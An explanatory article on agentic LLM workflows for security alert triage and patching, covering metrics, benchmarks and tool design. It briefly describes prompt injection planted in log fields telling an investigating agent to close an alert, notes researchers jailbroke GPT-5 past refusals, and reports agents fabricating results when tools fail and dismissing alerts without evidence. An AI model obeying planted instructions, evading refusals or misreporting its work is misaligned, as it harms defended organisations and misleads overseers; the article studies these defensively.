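# Agentic AI workflows for security decisions: tool use, planning, reflection and multi-agent collaboration

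## What an agentic workflow is and where security teams use it

In an agentic workflow, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) completes a task in several steps rather than in a single answer. Between steps, ordinary software runs the searches, commands or tests the model specifies and returns the results to it. Security teams use these workflows to investigate warnings of possible attacks, find and fix software flaws, and rehearse attacks on their own systems.

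An agentic workflow is built around an agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. Some workflows divide the work among several agents. The harm from a mistake depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A bad summary wastes some reading time, but wrongly dismissing a warning can leave an intruder inside a network.

### The security work

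A large organization keeps logs of what happens on its computers, such as who logged in, which programs started and which addresses a server contacted. A security information and event management system (SIEM) stores these logs, makes them searchable and raises an alert when an event matches a detection rule. The security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches the alerts and responds to attacks. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) places the rise of SIEMs and SOCs in the 2000s and 2010s, and counts alert fatigue among the weaknesses of that period's approach.

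Analysts develop alert fatigue because the people who write detection rules tune them for broad coverage, so the rules also fire on a lot of harmless activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at a large operation process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Many of the others are "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that environment. For example, an administrator's script that runs at three in the morning looks much like an intruder's until someone finds the maintenance record.

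Alert triage is the first decision on an alert, in which an analyst either dismisses it or escalates it for deeper investigation. A dismissed alert may never get a second look, so dismissing one wrongly can let an attack continue. A needless escalation wastes the time of an analyst who already has too many alerts to read.

The other main line of work is finding and patching vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw. A program can check much of the result, which matters a great deal for agents. If an input that crashed the software before the patch no longer does, and the existing tests still pass, that is evidence that the patch works, obtained without relying on a model's assessment. Triage rarely allows a comparable check. For example, the logs may not contain the fact needed to tell whether seven logins in three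 minutes were an attack.

### The agent loop

The history hₜ is all the text the model receives as input at step t of the loop.

1. Software assembles the starting history h₀: the instructions, the alert, and a description of the tools the model may request.
2. The model reads hₜ and writes an action aₜ. This is either a tool call, which is a structured request such as "all events for this user between 9:00 and 9:10", or a final answer.
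3. If it is a tool call, ordinary software executes it and returns an observation oₜ. The observation may contain records, an empty result or an error message.
4. Software appends the action and the observation, so that hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ), and the model takes its next turn.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs.

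In one alert that Tsegai and colleagues studied, the SIEM flagged a successful login to a mail server by an employee's account, from an address inside the company, and rated its severity 3 out of 15. The records below come from their study, but the division into two searches and the final answer are illustrative.

| Step | Action | Observation added to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Search for this account's logins around the time of the alert | Seven successful logins in three minutes, all from one internal address |
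| 1 | Search for failed logins, or logins from outside, on the same account | No matching records |
| 2 | Final answer: dismiss, since a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce this pattern | None; the loop ends |

In the actual run, the agent that gathered the evidence reached the opposite conclusion. It proposed to escalate, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person typing and looked scripted. Two more agents then reviewed the same records and correctly overturned the proposal, as the alert was benign. The searches had returned the necessary evidence, but the first agent misread it, and a longer loop would not necessarily have fixed that.

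The history also contains all the information the model has about the case, so a record that no search retrieved cannot affect the decision. Search results arrive as text alongside the instructions, and the model has to distinguish the two. Logs are bulky, so the history grows quickly. To save space, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built shows its investigating agent the newest result in full and only compact summaries of earlier ones, which may omit a detail that matters later.

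### Four design patterns

Most descriptions of agentic workflows use four patterns that the computer scientist Andrew Ng popularized in his 2024 letter *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*.

- Reflection: the model examines its own work and looks for ways to improve it. In triage, it might reread a draft decision to dismiss an alert and ask which claims the records support.
- Tool use: the model can request web searches, code execution or other functions. A log search through the SIEM is the obvious security case.
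- Planning: the model works out a sequence of steps towards a goal and carries them out, such as identifying the machine, then tracing the account, then looking for similar activity elsewhere.
- Multi-agent collaboration: several agents split up a task or debate it. One might gather evidence while another argues against the conclusion.

The patterns overlap. Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection* describes the simplest form of reflection as prompting a model to criticize its own output and then rewrite it. In another version, the model runs unit tests on its code and reflects on the failures, which is also tool use. In a third, a separate agent supplies the criticism, which is also multi-agent collaboration. The distinction matters for security decisions because a failed test gives the model new information, which rereading the same text may not do.

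Ng based his case for the patterns on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Answering in one pass, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them and the newer, stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0%. GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. Adding the loop therefore appeared to help more than moving up a model generation, and this result did a lot to make agentic workflows popular.

The figures are now outdated, and they were always a weak guide to security work. Ng's team collected them from several research groups, and "up to" marks the best result among various designs. Programming problems also suit the method unusually well, because a program can run a candidate solution and check whether it works. Models have changed since then too, and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), an evaluation of language models on security incident analysis, suggests that newer ones may need progressively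 less of the workflow built around them.

### Who chooses the next step

Two workflows with the same model and tools can differ in whether a programmer or the model determines the order of the steps. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" only for systems that follow predefined code paths, and "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. Others use the terms more loosely, and in a note on the guide, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. "Agentic workflow" commonly covers both kinds of system and mixtures of the two.

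In a fixed triage workflow, code might look up the machine, fetch the account's last hour of logins and prompt the model for a verdict. Every alert gets the same treatment, which makes the system easy to test and its mistakes easy to reproduce, but the system misses attacks that leave their traces in other data. Older SOC automation has the same limitation. Tsegai and colleagues point out that programs for scoring unusual log entries or linking related events follow a set procedure and do not decide what else to look up when the evidence is thin. An agent that chooses its own searches can follow an unexpected lead, but it can also stop searching too early.

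Many practical designs mix the two. In Tsegai and colleagues' system, code sets a fixed order for the phases (gather evidence, challenge the proposed decision, decide), while the model chooses the searches, up to five per round for up to three rounds.

Anthropic advises starting with the simplest arrangement and adding steps only when they demonstrably improve the outcome. Its guide describes several fixed arrangements that security teams can use. A program can pass work through a chain of prompts with a check between them, route different kinds of input to different prompts, or run several prompts on the same code and flag it if any of them finds a vulnerability. Model-directed agents suit problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but they cost more and their errors can compound. This advice comes from a company that sells the models and is based on experience with customers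 rather than controlled comparisons, though recommending simpler systems does not obviously serve the company's commercial interest.

Errors can compound over the steps of an investigation. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result, a ten-step investigation succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real investigations may not fit these assumptions. An agent may notice from a later result that it took a wrong turn, which helps, or it may interpret every later result in the light of an early misreading, which makes things worse.

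### Two senses of robustness

A workflow for security decisions has to stay correct when evidence is noisy, missing or new, and when an attacker has written part of it.

SOCs normally work with poor evidence. Machines fail to send their logs, clocks are out of sync, and a software update produces events that nobody has seen before. Sometimes the available records cannot show whether an alert is a real attack. Among 225 attack alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found three whose log line also occurred in harmless activity, identical except for the timestamp and process number. An agent cannot determine from such a line alone whether it came from an attack, so it has to find other evidence or report that it cannot tell.

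Security is one of a few fields where attackers may have shaped the evidence an agent reads. Attackers choose the usernames they try, the web addresses they request and the names of the files they leave behind, and all of these end up in logs. They can use this for prompt injection, which is planting text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For instance, a web request might include a sentence telling whoever investigates it to close the alert. Attackers can also mislead an agent without instructions, by making their activity resemble routine maintenance or by hiding it among decoys.

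Good results under ordinary noise are weak evidence of how a system will perform against an attacker, because an attacker can adapt to it. A system that misjudges one alert in fifty under normal conditions might misjudge every alert from an attacker who has worked out which kind it gets wrong.

### What researchers have built so far

Nie, Guo and colleagues give the broadest picture of the field in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, an August 2026 review of 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. They searched Google Scholar and the main academic databases for terms such as "LLM agent" and "multi-agent" paired with security terms, and kept 48 of the 108 candidates. Following citations backwards and forwards from those 48 raised the pool to 144, and a full inspection left the final 100.

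The reviewers sorted the work into eleven categories. Two tie for the largest: one covers vulnerability detection and analysis, and the other combines intrusion detection and incident response. The narrower tasks within the categories show more clearly what the agents do. A paper can count towards several of them.

| Task | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 32% |
| Automating simulated attacks ("red teaming") | 25% |
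| Analyzing logs and network traffic for anomalies | 22% |
| Automating incident response | 17% |
| Investigating incidents | 13% |
| Generating patches | 6% |
| Triaging alerts | 2% |

The figure for alert triage is strikingly low given how much of a SOC's day the task takes up, but it is probably an undercount. The search terms included "penetration testing", "fuzzing" and "malware detection" but nothing about alerts, triage or SOCs, so papers on those subjects could only be found through citations or looser matches. The classification is also strict. Cognitive SOC, a reviewed system with a dedicated triage agent, is listed under log analysis and incident response but not under triage. Nie and colleagues also left out work available only as preprints, so the review lags behind a field where much work first appears as preprints. It covers the academic literature up to early 2026 reasonably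 well but is a poor guide to what companies run today.

Single-agent designs make up 54% of the papers and multi-agent designs 46%. RepoAudit, a typical single agent, explores a code repository function by function, keeps its findings in memory and validates each suspected bug before reporting it. In some multi-agent systems, each agent handles one part of the job. In others, a planning agent directs specialists. HPTSA's planner, for example, examines a target and launches separate agents to exploit previously unknown flaws. In a few systems, agents of equal standing debate or vote.

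In 88% of the papers, the model both plans and acts, but only 15% use a model, or a module built around one, as a critic, verifier or judge of another component's output. Some of the remaining systems rely on conventional programs for checking. Across all the papers, 18% combine the model with tools for static analysis (examining code without running it), formal reasoning or verification. Most of these systems work on code, where such tools already exist.

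Nie and colleagues conclude that security agents can now act, but their authority is not yet bounded and their behavior is not yet auditable. Authority is bounded when something other than the model's judgment limits what the agent can do. Behavior is auditable when a person can later reconstruct what the agent looked at and why it acted. The counts support this conclusion, at least for published research. Only 13% of the papers describe a layer that constrains, filters or audits the agent, and most of the systems run without routine human intervention. Seventy of the 100 papers report no measure of safety or reliability. Eighteen examine whether the system gives stable results across repeated runs or altered conditions, six measure resistance to prompt injection, and one measures whether the agent calls the right tools.

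Most of the papers offer no evidence about what happens when somebody attacks the agent, which is a practical problem for anyone choosing among the published designs. The designs may have safeguards that the papers didn't measure, although the builders of a research prototype have less reason to add safeguards than a company about to connect an agent to its firewall.

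## Choosing the decision, pricing its errors and designing the test

Published papers contain little evidence about how their systems fail, so a team that wants to use one of these systems has to test it on its own work. The team needs a decision narrow enough to test, such as "dismiss or escalate this alert", which has two possible answers, rather than "handle phishing", which covers many decisions.

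A decision is a good candidate for automation if it comes up often, so that automating it saves time and test cases accumulate. Its mistakes are reversible, or at least come to light before they do much damage, and someone can find out later what the right answer was. Few security decisions have all of these properties.

| Decision | Frequency | Undoing a mistake | Establishing the right answer |
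|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or escalate an alert | Very high | Easy after a needless escalation, hard after a wrong dismissal | Hard, unless someone staged the attack |
| Cut a laptop off from the network | Moderate | Quick, but the user loses working time | Possible after a full investigation |
| Accept a patch | Low to moderate | Usually easy, though the flaw may stay open meanwhile | Partly automatic, by rerunning the crash and the tests |
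| Wipe a server | Low | Impossible without a backup | Often impossible, since the evidence is gone |

Triage is attractive to automate mainly because there is so much of it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* measures models against the work of a junior analyst, on the grounds that senior work depends heavily on human judgment and leaves less room for automation. But errors in easy, frequent work can still be serious.

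A SOC's own records are a biased sample of those errors. Analysts investigate only the alerts that a system escalates, so they discover its false alarms but not the attacks it dismissed, and a system that dismisses too much looks good. Researchers avoid this problem by staging attacks and recording which log events belong to them. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues' triage benchmark, an alert counts as an attack if it matches one of these events and as benign otherwise.

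### What the metrics measure

A triage system can escalate an attack (a true positive, TP), escalate harmless activity (a false positive, FP), dismiss an attack (a false negative, FN) or dismiss harmless activity (a true negative, TN). The usual metrics are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

The table below applies them to two cases. The first is a test set, ALERT-BENCH's main sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks. A multi-agent system caught 218 of the attacks, missed 7 and raised 12 false alarms. The second is an invented SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attacks. Its system has almost the same error rates, catching 97% of attacks and escalating 1.2% of harmless alerts.

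| Metric | Formula | Test set | Invented SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of escalated alerts that are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 94.8% | 7.5% |
| Recall: share of attacks that the system escalates | TP / (TP + FN) | 96.9% | 97% |
| False-negative rate: share of attacks that it dismisses | FN / (TP + FN) | 3.1% | 3% |
| Investigation load: share of all alerts that go to analysts | (TP + FP) / all alerts | 18.4% | 1.3% |
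| Negative predictive value: share of dismissed alerts that are harmless | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.3% | 99.997% |

On an average day, the invented SOC's system escalates 9.7 of the 10 attacks and about 120 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Analysts therefore receive about 130 alerts, of which about 7.5% are real. The system makes errors at the same rates as before, but precision has collapsed because attacks make up 0.1% of the alerts instead of 18%. If π is the share of attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates), then

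precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When attacks are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 7.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 14%. Even at 7.5% precision, the analysts are much better off reading 130 alerts than 10,000.

Any one of these metrics can look excellent for a useless system. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a system that dismisses everything has an investigation load of zero. In the invented SOC, 99.9% of its dismissals would be correct. Escalating everything gives perfect recall, and escalating only the most blatant attack of the day gives perfect precision. An evaluation needs at least the false-negative rate and the investigation load, measured on the same alerts, and the share of those alerts that are attacks.

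### When to escalate

Suppose that reviewing an alert costs c and that missing an attack causes an average loss of L. Given the evidence, the alert has probability p of being an attack. Escalating costs c whether or not the alert is real. Dismissing costs nothing if the alert is harmless and L if it is an attack, so its expected cost is pL. Escalating is therefore cheaper when pL > c, or

p > c / L.

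If a review costs $40 and a missed attack costs $10,000, an agent should escalate any alert with more than a 0.4% chance of being an attack. That includes an alert it rates 99% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 1% is more than twice the threshold. An agent that picks the more likely answer is using a threshold of 50%, which would make sense only if a review cost half as much as a missed attack.

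We can use the same prices to compare whole systems. Here are four policies for the invented SOC, with their F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and many papers use it as their main metric.

| Policy | Attacks missed per day | Alerts to review per day | F1 | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 10,000 | 0.002 | $400,000 |
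| Catch 97% of attacks, escalate 1.2% of harmless alerts | 0.3 | 130 | 0.14 | $8,200 |
| Catch 80% of attacks, escalate 0.2% of harmless alerts | 2 | 28 | 0.42 | $21,100 |

F1 doesn't account for the cost of missed attacks or false alarms. The system that catches 80% of attacks has three times the F1 score of the one that catches 97%, but it costs more than twice as much to use. It would be cheaper only if a missed attack cost less than about $2,400.

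L is the hardest number to estimate. It should count only the extra loss from dismissing this alert. Missing the first alert may do little harm if the attack will set off twenty more, but an alert from the server that controls everyone's passwords may be the only warning. A SOC can use different values of L for different machines and try a range for each. If a human reviewer recognizes only a fraction d of the attacks they see, the threshold rises to c / (dL). Once the analysts' queue is full, each new escalation displaces another alert, so they should review the alerts with the highest pL first.

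The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the alerts the agent rates at 1% turn out to be attacks. An agent's stated confidence may not be calibrated. In the mail-server case described earlier, the agent gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, a team can try several cutoffs on labeled alerts, choose the one with the lowest total cost and confirm the choice on fresh alerts.

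### How many attacks a test needs

Only the attacks in a test provide information about the false-negative rate. A test with 10,000 alerts and 10 attacks therefore has only 10 cases for estimating the error rate that matters most.

Suppose a system catches all n attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability is 5% when m is about 1%, and lower when m is higher, so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3/n, so a test of 30 attacks without a miss would only show that the rate is probably below 10%.

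When there are some misses, a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives a plausible range for the miss rate. For 7 misses in 225 attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 6.3%. In the invented SOC, that means anywhere from roughly one missed attack a week to more than four. Twelve false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts give an interval of about 0.7% to 2.0% for the false-positive rate, or between 70 and 200 needless escalations a day. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the system on a second scenario, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts, which gives an interval of about 1% to 24%.

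These intervals assume that the attacks are independent and resemble those the SOC will face. The 225 attack alerts come from a single four-day campaign, and 220 of them record two kinds of web scanning, in which an intruder sends many similar requests to look for hidden pages or weak points. The other five come from a scan for network services and an attempt to gain administrator rights, and the system missed four of them. The overall miss rate of 3.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the system detects the less common stages of an intrusion.

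A test still needs examples of attacks when the decision is narrow. A team might start by automating decisions only on alerts about successful mail logins, which made up 433 of the 1,247 alerts in the sample. None of the 433 was an attack, so the team could use them to measure how often a system raises false alarms on mail logins, but not to test whether it would notice a stolen password.

Auditing dismissed alerts at random is a poor way to find misses. In the invented SOC, an auditor would have to recheck about 33,000 dismissals to expect to find one missed attack. It is more practical to measure misses by planting attacks, either staged by hired people or replayed from recordings, and to measure false alarms separately on ordinary traffic. The precision formula then uses the two rates to estimate precision at the SOC's real share of attacks. These tests do not cover an attacker who studies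 the system and adapts, because that attacker will not choose methods at random.

### What the current benchmarks test

The main public benchmarks for defensive work differ in how much of the evidence the agent has to find for itself, which can matter more than the choice of model. *SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025) reviews research on closed-loop security agents, which find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. It cites an exploit-writing agent whose success rate rose from 7% to 87% when it received the published description of the flaw.

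| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What it must produce | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberSOCEval* | A report on malware or on an attacker's methods | Choices from a list of options | No model close to the maximum in late 2025 |
| SIABench | Files from an attack and a set of questions, or an alert with its network traffic | Answers, or a verdict of true or false alarm | Best model answered every question in 8 of 25 investigations |
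| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question, some background and a database of logs | One specific answer, such as an account identifier | Best average score 0.606 out of 1 |
| ALERT-BENCH | One alert and access to a SIEM | Dismiss or escalate | Five common approaches missed 40% to 70% of attacks; a multi-agent system missed 3.1% |

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) mainly tests reading comprehension. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the model answers multiple-choice questions about what a suspicious program did in an isolated test environment, or about a threat-intelligence report supplied as page images. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the model selects all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correctly selected options by the number that are either correct or selected. If A and C are correct and the model picks A, C and D, it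 scores zero on exact match and two thirds on Jaccard. Models that reason at length before answering gained less on these questions than they do in coding and mathematics. An analyst's assistant needs this reading skill, but a good score isn't evidence that it can find the right report.

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gives an agent command-line tools and the files from an incident, such as a copy of a computer's memory. Its 25 investigations contain 229 questions. On memory analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of the questions in easy cases and 33% in hard ones. A separate part has 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each comes with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent has to interpret the evidence but not find it.

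The SIABench team took several precautions worth copying. The investigations come from public training exercises with published solutions, so the researchers reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to make memorized answers less useful. They also rewrote leading questions, so "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" became a question about whether a port scan had occurred. When GPT-5 refused some tasks on policy grounds, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. That choice is less suitable for a buyer's test, and a SOC that won't use jailbreaks in production should count a refusal as a failure.

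Agents have to search much more in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight multi-step attacks in the cloud systems of a fictional company, collected 57 tables of logs, and drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses involved. A language model wrote questions that start from one alert and ask about something connected to another, so the graph provides a definite answer and a path to it. Agents answer 589 test questions by querying the database without a description of its tables.

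A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer that contains an earlier finding on the path gets partial credit: 0.4 for the finding just before the end, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Because these averages include partial credit, the best model may have answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

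The benchmark also relies on alerts from earlier detection. GPT-4o scored 0.459 with only the alert records, 0.260 with both alert records and raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. An attack that sets off few alerts would therefore probably be harder to investigate than these scores suggest.

ALERT-BENCH is the closest of the four to actual triage because the agent starts with an alert, chooses its own searches and decides whether to close the case. But both of its scenarios come from a single family of staged recordings, so a SOC would still need to confirm a good result on its own logs.

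### Scoring the steps

A correct final answer can come from a bad investigation. Across the five common approaches on ALERT-BENCH, agents correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts without retrieving any records, but they also dismissed 211 attacks that way. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same share as in the whole test set, so the agents did no better than if they had dismissed alerts at random. A score based only on final answers would still count the 937 as successes.

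Many published evaluations would not detect this. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 29 contain no measure of how the agent reached its result. Thirty-two measure cost or the amount of text processed, 21 count steps, and 11 measure how often the agent makes unsupported claims. Nie and colleagues note that a final score cannot show whether an agent invented evidence or used its tools incorrectly.

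The opposite mistake is to measure whether an agent's claims link to evidence but not whether it accomplished the task. An agent can cite a real record for every statement and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the evaluation of Cognitive SOC, a system that writes accounts of alerts for analysts, 99.6% of the system's claims linked to evidence, but Nie and colleagues found no measure of whether it accomplished the task.

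Khurana and Jain object that scoring only the outcome can reward a brittle script as much as careful reasoning from evidence. They propose separate checks for each stage of the work, fixed budgets for time, text and tool calls, and grades from 1 to 5 for abilities such as planning and tool use. They also define an overall score that multiplies success by efficiency, with a penalty for using more capability than the task needs. The separate checks are more useful for triage because the overall score doesn't show where a system failed, and its penalty could discourage the additional search that a dismissal sometimes requires.

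Evaluators shouldn't require an agent to follow one reference path. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that reached the right answer by a longer route than the reference solution. For triage, it makes more sense to check whether the agent retrieved the evidence needed to decide, whether the records support each claim in its explanation, and whether it stayed within its permissions. The log of each run should therefore contain every search and its result, and distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. Both can leave the agent with no records, but a failed search provides no evidence that the activity didn't happen.

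### What to compare the system with

The minimum comparison for an elaborate workflow is a single agent with the same model, tools and amount of computing. Without this comparison, a better score might be due to a stronger model, better access to the logs or more attempts rather than the workflow.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how easily the benefit of extra attempts can be mistaken for the benefit of a better method. GPT-4o scored 0.354 with one attempt per question and 0.563 with up to three, whether or not it criticized its failures before trying again, though two smaller models gained about 0.03 from the criticism. In all of these runs, the agent retried only when its answer scored badly, which requires knowing the right answer, so a working SOC could not expect the same improvement.

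Limits on searching can also change how models rank. With five turns to query the database, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about the same as GPT-4o. With 25 turns, o4-mini scored about 0.37 and GPT-4o about 0.3.

Few papers make the necessary comparisons. Nie and colleagues found that 9% compare their agent with a plain language model and 26% remove parts of the system to see which ones matter. Tsegai and colleagues make both comparisons better than most, but the approaches in their main comparison use between about 5,000 and 34,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert. On 300 alerts, their full multi-agent system used more than five times as many tokens as a version cut down to a single agent, and its advantage in F1 was small enough to be due to chance. They did not let the single agent use the saved tokens for more searches.

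Both systems should run on the same alerts, so that the tester can examine the cases where only one was right. They should also run more than once, since decisions vary between runs. Tsegai and colleagues ran each of the five approaches once per alert, so their confidence intervals do not capture this variation.

The comparison should also include a cheap program that doesn't use a language model. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 178 hand-labeled alerts. A linear support vector machine, a simple statistical classifier that learns from labeled examples, had the highest F1 score for separating real from false alarms.

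On ALERT-BENCH's main sample, two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An even simpler program that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would miss five attacks and raise no false alarms, beating the multi-agent system on both counts. Whoever wrote it would need the labels in advance, which the agents did not have, and ordinary visitors also trigger such rules on real web servers. But a sample on which a two-rule filter can win is weak evidence that triage needs an agent's investigation.

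## Giving the agent tools and evidence

When a simple filter can't settle an alert, the agent has to look for more evidence. Even a capable model will make confident mistakes if it searches the wrong field or receives only five of the records and treats them as the complete set.

### How a tool call works

The model's starting history includes a description of each tool it may request. The description contains a name, a sentence about what the tool does, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and the values each one accepts. A tool for searching login records might have this description:

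```json
{
  "name": "search_logins",
  "description": "Search login events for one account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": {"type": "string"},
      "start":   {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "end":     {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "outcome": {"enum": ["success", "failure", "any"]}
    },
    "required": ["account", "start", "end", "outcome"],
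    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A call then takes four steps.

1. Request: the model writes the tool's name and a value for each parameter, such as an account, a ten-minute period and the outcome "failure".
2. Validation: the software that runs the tools compares the request with the schema. It would reject the outcome "failed", which is not on the list, and the schema's last line makes it reject any parameter the schema doesn't mention.
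3. Execution: the software turns the request into a query in the SIEM's own language and runs it with its own credentials, so the model never needs a password.
4. Result: the software adds the matching records, or an error message, to the model's history.

Validation catches malformed requests, but a well-formed search for the wrong account passes every check.

Developers used to write a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard originally from Anthropic, replaces these with a common interface. The owner of a SIEM writes one MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and runs calls to them, and any compatible application can connect to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

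The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and advises applications to set time limits and log every call. It separates protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist, from execution errors, such as a date out of range. Execution errors carry a flag called `isError`, and applications should pass them to the model so it can correct its request. But the protocol standardizes only the form of a result, so a server that ignores half of a query can still return records with `isError` set to false.

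### Reasoning between calls

Many agents use tools by following ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes brief reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result, and reasons again before the next call. Chain-of-thought prompting, an earlier method, also had the model write out its reasoning but gave it no tools. *AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in this earlier method could carry from one step to the next because the model had no access to the outside world.

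Searching should make an agent's decisions more robust because it replaces recall with current evidence. The model was not trained on last night's logs, so without tools it can only judge an alert by what similar alerts usually mean. With search, the agent can also choose each query based on what it has already found. If suspicious traffic turns out to come from the company's own vulnerability scanner, for example, the agent can check the scanning schedule next.

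Some evidence suggests that an agent's written reasoning matters too. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one tool fail in each run. When they removed the written reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but the share of fabricated answers (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The reasoning seems to have given the agents a chance to detect results that looked incomplete.

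More reasoning doesn't always help, however. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected tool failures 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well.

### Three ways to search the logs

The most flexible design lets the model write its own queries in the SIEM's language. Models make many mistakes in these languages, which are less common in their training data than general programming languages. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* describes a 2025 project whose prompts had to forbid the model from using fields that did not exist in the logs. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), the best unaided model scored 0.149 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures how closely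 a query's wording matches a reference query. BLEU is a harsh measure because differently worded queries can return the same records. When software restricted the keywords and the order of clauses, 88% of the generated queries ran without changes. This is a big practical improvement, although a query can run without errors and still retrieve the wrong records.

In the second design, people write the queries in advance, and the model chooses among them and fills in the parameters. *StepFly* (2025), a system that automates troubleshooting guides, turns the query templates in those guides into small programs that the agent calls with values such as a start time. This avoids most syntax errors and the slow correction loops that follow them. But as with a fixed workflow, the agent can't run a query that nobody anticipated.

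The third design uses plain code to settle simple cases before any model runs. For example, code can dismiss an alert about port scanning if the traffic came from the approved scanner during a scheduled scan. The code takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and doesn't follow instructions planted in a log. But each dismissal rule also creates a blind spot that an intruder can use, for example by taking over the scanner. Such rules should be narrow, matching the address, time and type of alert together, and they should expire unless someone renews them.

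A SOC can combine all three. Code resolves the known cases and gathers the evidence every investigation needs, the menu covers the usual follow-up questions, and restricted free-form queries handle the rest.

### A test with and without log searches

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a workflow of roughly this kind at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They took two half-hour periods of logs from one web server in the AIT Log Data Set, a public collection of recordings with staged attacks. In the first period, an intruder scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. The second period contained no attack. The researchers invented the same alert for both, containing only the text "Suspicious behaviour".

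Each run went through these steps:

1. Code ran a fixed overview query on the logs of Suricata, a program that detects suspicious network traffic. The query counted events and alerts and listed the most frequent detection rules and addresses.
2. A model, the "investigator", chose up to four predefined queries, such as the addresses causing the most alerts or the web pages involved. It could write one query of its own, and it had to choose keywords for a search of the text logs.
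3. Code ran the searches under strict limits. Every database query covered a fixed period and returned at most five rows, and the model's own query could only read data.
4. A second call to the same model summarized the evidence.
5. A third call gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sent the case back for one more round of searching.

For comparison, the researchers gave the alert and the overview straight to the last step, with no further searches. They ran four models 100 times on each period in both arrangements. The table gives the percentages of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

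| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with searches | No attack, overview only | No attack, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

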